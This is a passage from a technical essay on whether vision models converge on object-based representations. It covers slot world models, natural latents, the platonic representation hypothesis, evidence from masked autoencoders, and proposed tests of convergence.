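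*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) suggests that poor slots caused much of the loss. The slots in *Causal-JEPA* often split an object or mixed it with the background. A world model with a newer slot encoder, trained without hiding any objects, solved Push-T in 84.7% of attempts. The full Causal-JEPA method, with the older slots, reached 85.3% in the same study. The newer encoder also used features from DINOv3 instead of DINOv2, so the improvement may not come entirely from better slots.

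The study then tested how well planning held up when the scenes changed, comparing the new slot model with a patch model built on DINOv2 and the single-vector model by Maes and colleagues. When objects changed appearance, the slot model did best, the patch model lost some accuracy, and the single-vector model failed in most cases. All three models had difficulty with a new background colour, especially the single-vector model. None coped when objects changed shape, which also changes how the objects move when pushed.

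In a second task, where a robot arm moves a cube, the slot and patch models both stayed close to their normal success rates. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore attribute much of the robustness to features learned from large photograph collections, whether or not a model divides them into slots. The single-vector model learns only from recordings of the task, so its failures may come from this narrow training rather than from its use of one vector. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing a world model that uses a single vector from DINOv3.

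## What emergence or absence would show about convergence

Nobody designed DINOv2 to represent objects, yet a slot model built on its patch vectors can find objects in them. One explanation is that scenes really divide into objects, so any capable learner arrives at the same units. This would be a special case of two broader hypotheses about learning.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It combines three claims:

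- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: learners with a wide variety of architectures learn and use roughly the same summaries.

A gear, for example, has a huge number of atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical and hopes to support the third partly with theorems. The proposed test of the third claim is to train a model in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then look for those abstractions inside the model.

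### Natural latents and rigid objects

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made the idea of a summary precise. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be parts of what a learner observes, such as patches of an image, and let Λ be a hidden variable. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the parts carry no information about one another: P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
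- **Redundancy.** Each part alone determines Λ, so H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i.

Suppose a learner already knows the shape of a wooden box and the distinctive markings all over it, and Λ is the box's position and orientation. The box can't bend, so a patch that clearly shows one corner reveals where the rest of the box must be, which is redundancy. Mediation holds if everything else that varies between patches, such as camera noise, is independent. Someone who knows the position and orientation then learns nothing about the right side of the box by looking at the left side.

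Real images meet these conditions only approximately. On a plain box, a patch from the middle of one side fits many positions. Treating several neighbouring patches as one part helps, because a larger part is more likely to include a corner. Also, a lamp that brightens the whole box makes the patches depend on one another, so Λ would have to include the lighting.

The redundancy condition can distinguish codes that fit the same images equally well. For example, a code for two balls at heights a and b might store u = (a + b) / √2 instead of storing a and b separately. A patch that shows only the first ball is enough to determine a but not u, which also depends on the second ball. So a is redundant across the first ball's patches, but u isn't redundant across either ball's patches. The condition therefore favours the code that stores a and b separately, but only once we know which patches belong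 to each ball.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who divide the observations into the same parts and make the same predictions about them. If Alice's variable Λ_A is a natural latent and Bob's variable Λ_B satisfies mediation, then Λ_A is a function of Λ_B. This is because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ_B, but each determines Λ_A. Λ_A must therefore be independent of itself given Λ_B, which is possible only if Λ_B leaves no uncertainty about it. The result also holds approximately when the conditions have small errors. If mediation holds exactly and each part leaves 0.05 bits of uncertainty about Λ_A, then Λ_B leaves at most 0.1 bits.

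The theorem guarantees that Bob has the information, but not that he represents it in any useful form. X₁ itself satisfies mediation, so Bob's variable could be a copy of one patch. A network that stored one corner of the box pixel by pixel would meet the requirement without representing a box. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth acknowledges that natural latents explain which information learners need to pass around, but much less about how they represent it.

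Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect learners to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, which suits a predictor with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that can be inferred from any single part, which suits a system that must handle missing parts. The first reason fits the finding by Brady and colleagues that a capacity penalty helped an autoencoder separate objects. It applies less well to vision transformers, whose hundreds of patch vectors can hold far more than a minimal summary.

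### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that the representations of different networks are becoming more alike and converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence includes a comparison showing that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between the same items in increasingly similar ways.

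One common measure compares nearest neighbours. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k items closest to item i in models A and B, then

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose four of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model are also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model. That photograph contributes a score of 0.4 to the average. With k neighbours and n items, unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,001 items.

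In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that model size can inflate such scores. Measures that compare all pairs of items at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), give unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the length of the vectors. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 24-layer models allow 576, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

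To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between items many times and recalculated the scores, including the choice of the best layers. After this, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. Models still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours.

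This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating a maximum over layers can make a global trend disappear, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

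Shared architecture is another possible cause of similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data statistics. That doesn't quite follow, since training could remove one kind of similarity while creating another. But the result does show why similarity scores for trained models need to be compared with scores for untrained ones.

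A more basic limitation for objects is that these comparisons mostly concern whole images or texts. Two models can both represent two photographs of kitchens as similar without separating the cups from the plates in either. A test of objects would have to compare patches within an image. The weaker hypothesis would be enough here, because grouping patches depends on which ones are close together, not on exact distances.

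Even identical groupings might not mean that two models represent the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this objection using the "disjunction problem" from the philosophy of mind. If a state responds to cups and occasionally to bowls, it could represent "cup" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "cup or bowl" and be right every time. Similarly, two models that group patches by colour would agree perfectly about the objects in CLEVR, because each object there has a single colour. The paper suggests looking at what a representation does in a task, which supports using experiments that edit object information and check the effect.

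### Two arguments about objects

The argument for convergence has four premises:

1. The learner had no bias towards objects.
2. It encodes objects in some stated sense.
3. The encoding comes from the structure of the scenes.
4. Independent learners find the same units.

The argument for architectural imposition starts from a test that slot models pass and generic models fail. It has three premises:

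1. The generic models had enough data and capacity to find objects.
2. The test would have detected objects if the generic models had encoded them.
3. The slot models differ from the generic models only in having slots.

If a single generic model encodes objects in a given sense, slots aren't necessary for that, but it takes several independent models to support convergence. If a single generic model fails, the cause may be its training or the test. Convergence also has to be assessed separately for each sense of "encoding objects". For example, vision transformers could converge on which patches belong together even if video predictors never learned to keep track of hidden balls.

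### Hidden biases in generic training

Generic models probably do have some bias towards objects. Li and colleagues credit the same-object signal to particular training methods, and these methods can provide indirect information about objects. If a photograph shows one dog in the middle, two crops of it probably both contain part of the dog. DINO is trained to match the crops, so it learns to associate the dog's ear with its paw. A caption such as "the red car" gives all the patches of the car a common description, and a category label does much the same.

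The photographs are also biased towards objects, because people point cameras at things and tend to centre them. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object. The patch grid adds another bias by grouping neighbouring pixels before any learning.

However, none of these hints marks the boundary between one zebra and the next. The label "zebra" applies to both animals, and if one crop shows the left zebra and another shows the right one, DINO's training rewards the network for treating them alike. Yet some heads in several of these networks separate objects of the same category, even though these methods might be expected to merge them. The grid alone doesn't explain this separation, since the spatial requests that separate individuals in DINOv2 were close to chance in an untrained network.

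The bias in the photographs is harder to dismiss. A good test would be to train the same networks on footage that nobody framed, such as recordings from fixed cameras or cameras worn by animals.

The argument for convergence requires only that the learners have different biases, none of which favours objects in particular. If they still find the same units, no single bias is likely to be responsible. Requiring learners without any bias would be the wrong standard. Codes that mix objects can fit the same images as codes that separate them, so nothing would lead an unbiased learner to prefer the codes that separate them.

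This makes it more important that the learners be independent, and so far their independence is limited. The eight networks in *Objects as Addresses* are all vision transformers of the same size, trained on photographs. They differ mainly in their training methods and collections of photographs, so their agreement could still come from the patch grid or from how people take pictures.

### Labels in the tests

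Human labels can also influence the test itself. Li and colleagues trained their probe on outlines drawn by people. Its success on new photographs shows that the patch vectors contain enough information to recover the outlined regions, but not that the network represents them in preference to other divisions of the image.

Researchers could check this by training the same probe on outlines taken from other photographs. These outlines would have realistic sizes, shapes and positions but would not match the objects in the image. If the probe learned to predict them nearly as well as the true outlines, much of its score would come from distance and position.

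*Objects as Addresses* reduces this problem because it uses labels only to choose attention heads. Picking the best of the 144 heads in each network could produce a high score by luck, as could picking the best layers when comparing models, but testing the chosen heads on other photographs removes that advantage. The heads also ranked similarly in the two photograph collections, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98.

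The labels still determined what the researchers looked for. A search for heads that separate bright regions from shaded ones might also have succeeded. The study is therefore good evidence that these networks compute something close to objects as humans see them, but weaker evidence that objects are their main units.

To show that the encoding comes from the scenes, researchers have to change the scenes while keeping the learner the same. Xie and Alanwar did this with a video predictor, which tracked a hidden moving ball far more often after extra training on normal motion than after training on motionless scenes. For still images, researchers could similarly train one network on ordinary photographs and another on pictures whose parts no longer occur in stable combinations.

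### The hard case of masked autoencoders

The masked autoencoder (MAE) is one of the best tests of hidden biases because it learns without matched crops, captions or category labels. If labels and crops were responsible for the object information in other networks, MAE should lack it, and some results suggest that it does. The table compares MAE with other networks on three tests, though the networks in different columns are not always the same size.

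| Network | Same-object probe, all pairs | Best attention head, same-category pairs | Questions about CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 0.795 | 98.9% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 0.812 | 99.0% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 0.779 | 96.5% |
| Supervised | 84.2% | 0.648 | – |
| Score without information about the objects | 72.6% | 0.5 | – |

Singal also found a weak same-object signal in MAE, with an AUC of 0.54 on COCO photographs, though this test used only one layer and one probe. The attention result did hold on COCO, where MAE and DINOv3 tied for first at 0.765.

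The supervised network shows the opposite pattern, doing fairly well with the same-object probe but poorly at separating objects of the same category. A likely explanation is that knowledge of categories helps on the same-object probe, because nearly all pairs of patches from different objects also come from different categories. Training on labels supplies this knowledge, which MAE lacks. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for both patterns.

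MAE's low score can't simply mean that the quadratic probe has the wrong form. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors that enter an attention head, the match between one patch's query and the other's key is

qᵢ·kⱼ = hᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) hⱼ

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. This has the same form as the probe's score, xᵀWy. Apart from details such as how the network rescales the vectors, a probe with the right matrix could therefore separate objects of one category as well as MAE's best query-key match, which had an AUC of 0.794.

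Apparently, the trained probe didn't find such a matrix, or the matrix didn't help much with the task. The probe learned mostly from pairs that could be separated by category, and it needed one cut-off that worked for every photograph, which an AUC computed within each photograph does not require.

The result for questions about CLEVR is weaker evidence that MAE itself represents objects. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues gave all of MAE's patch vectors to a 15-layer transformer, which could have combined them into objects itself. MAE also learned to reconstruct pixels, so its vectors probably keep many details of the image. But keeping details isn't enough to do well. Two autoencoders from image generators generally did worse in the same study, even though a decoder can rebuild the image from their grids of vectors. They were also smaller than MAE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect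 of what MAE learned.

MAE's results therefore don't support the claim that objects appear in representations only when labels, captions or matched crops indicate them. The attention results suggest that learning to fill in missing patches can be enough for a model to separate individual objects, though the ImageNet photographs MAE learned from may also have helped. These results concern only a few attention heads, not whole patch vectors.

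Each kind of test supports a different conclusion:

| Test | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe on pairs of patches | The vectors contain enough information to recover labelled objects | Another layer, probe or training set might succeed |
| Attention heads chosen with labels | The network computes something that separates objects | The information may be spread over many heads |
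| Questions answered by a large downstream model | The vectors contain the details that the questions require | The downstream model may be too small or have too few examples |
| Editing activations | The network uses the edited information | The edit may have missed the part that the network uses |

### Whether slots explain the difference

The argument for imposition can fail when a test misses information that a network has, as with MAE. Its premise about data and capacity is also often doubtful. Even when autoencoders and slot models learn from the same images, the autoencoders' training may discard details that another method would keep, as it seems to have done in the Atari experiments. A poor result for one training method is therefore weak evidence about generic models as a group.

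Slot models and generic models usually differ in other ways besides the slots. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues acknowledge that the best slot models in their study were much smaller than networks such as DINOv2, and were trained on the same rendered datasets that the questions were about. Training on photographs could make generic models look worse than they are in such a test, though it did not greatly hinder DINOv2 and MAE on CLEVR.

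Comparing DINOv2 with DINOSAURv2 comes closer to isolating the effect of slots, because DINOSAURv2's slots can't contain information about an image that was missing from DINOv2's patch vectors. Slots may therefore explain why object information is more explicit in DINOSAURv2, but not why the information is present.

Giving a model separate places for objects doesn't guarantee that it will use them. One model in the study had a separate convolutional network for each expected object, all trained jointly with the question-answering task. It scored among the lowest, along with a single convolutional network trained the same way.

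Convergence and imposition are not strict alternatives, because an architecture can force a model to divide a scene into parts without determining whether those parts are objects. Slot Attention, for example, sets the number of parts and makes them compete, but the images determine which pixels are grouped together.

### Scenes assembled from objects

Datasets of rendered scenes can have object structure built in. The program behind CLEVR chooses a shape, colour, material and position for each object and then draws the objects together, so a short description of an image is almost certain to be a list of objects. A model that learns to represent objects from these images has recovered the structure that the program put there.

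Testing on CLEVR is still a fair test of part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's proposed experiment for convergence uses an environment with known abstractions, and CLEVR is one. It can show whether different learners find objects when the data contain them, but not that the physical world divides up in the same way, which is the abstractability claim.

Models trained on photographs avoid part of this problem because they couldn't have learned their units from CLEVR's program. But the program still supplies the correct answers, and the boundaries of objects in its scenes are always clear. People could reasonably disagree about how many things are in a photograph of a heap of leaves, a river or a coat on a hook. If a network divided scenes into different units than people do, a scene with three solids on a grey floor would be unlikely to reveal it.

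Wentworth proposes testing abstractability by simulating a system in detail and measuring which information about one region helps to predict distant regions. This test would not use a fixed list of objects. Simulations of sand, water and things that break could show when objects are good summaries and when other summaries work better.

### Agreement between models and with people

Most of the tests compare a network with outlines or labels made by people. This measures human-compatibility, which is separate from convergence because two models can match people equally well and still differ from each other. If two models each agree with people on 80% of decisions about whether two patches belong together, they agree with each other on every decision when they make the same mistakes, on 68% when their mistakes are independent, and on only 60% when they never make the same mistake.

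Two models might both group a cyclist with the bicycle, or an object with its shadow, when human labels separate them. The models would then agree with each other more than with people, which would support convergence on units that differ from the labelled ones.

Researchers could test for convergence directly by using each model to group the patches of the same photographs without labels, then scoring the groupings against each other with the adjusted Rand index. They would need to compare the result with groupings based only on colour and position, because two models that relied on those cues would also agree. Untrained versions of the networks would show how much agreement comes from the architecture. MAE and a diffusion generator would make a more informative pair than DINOv2 and DINOv3, whose training methods are closely related.

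Wentworth describes a broader version of this experiment in *The Plan*. Researchers would train networks with several architectures on different collections of images or video, work out what each network represents, and look for what they have in common. Wentworth considers this side of the research much less developed than the theory of natural latents, partly because nobody yet knows in general how networks represent structure in the environment.
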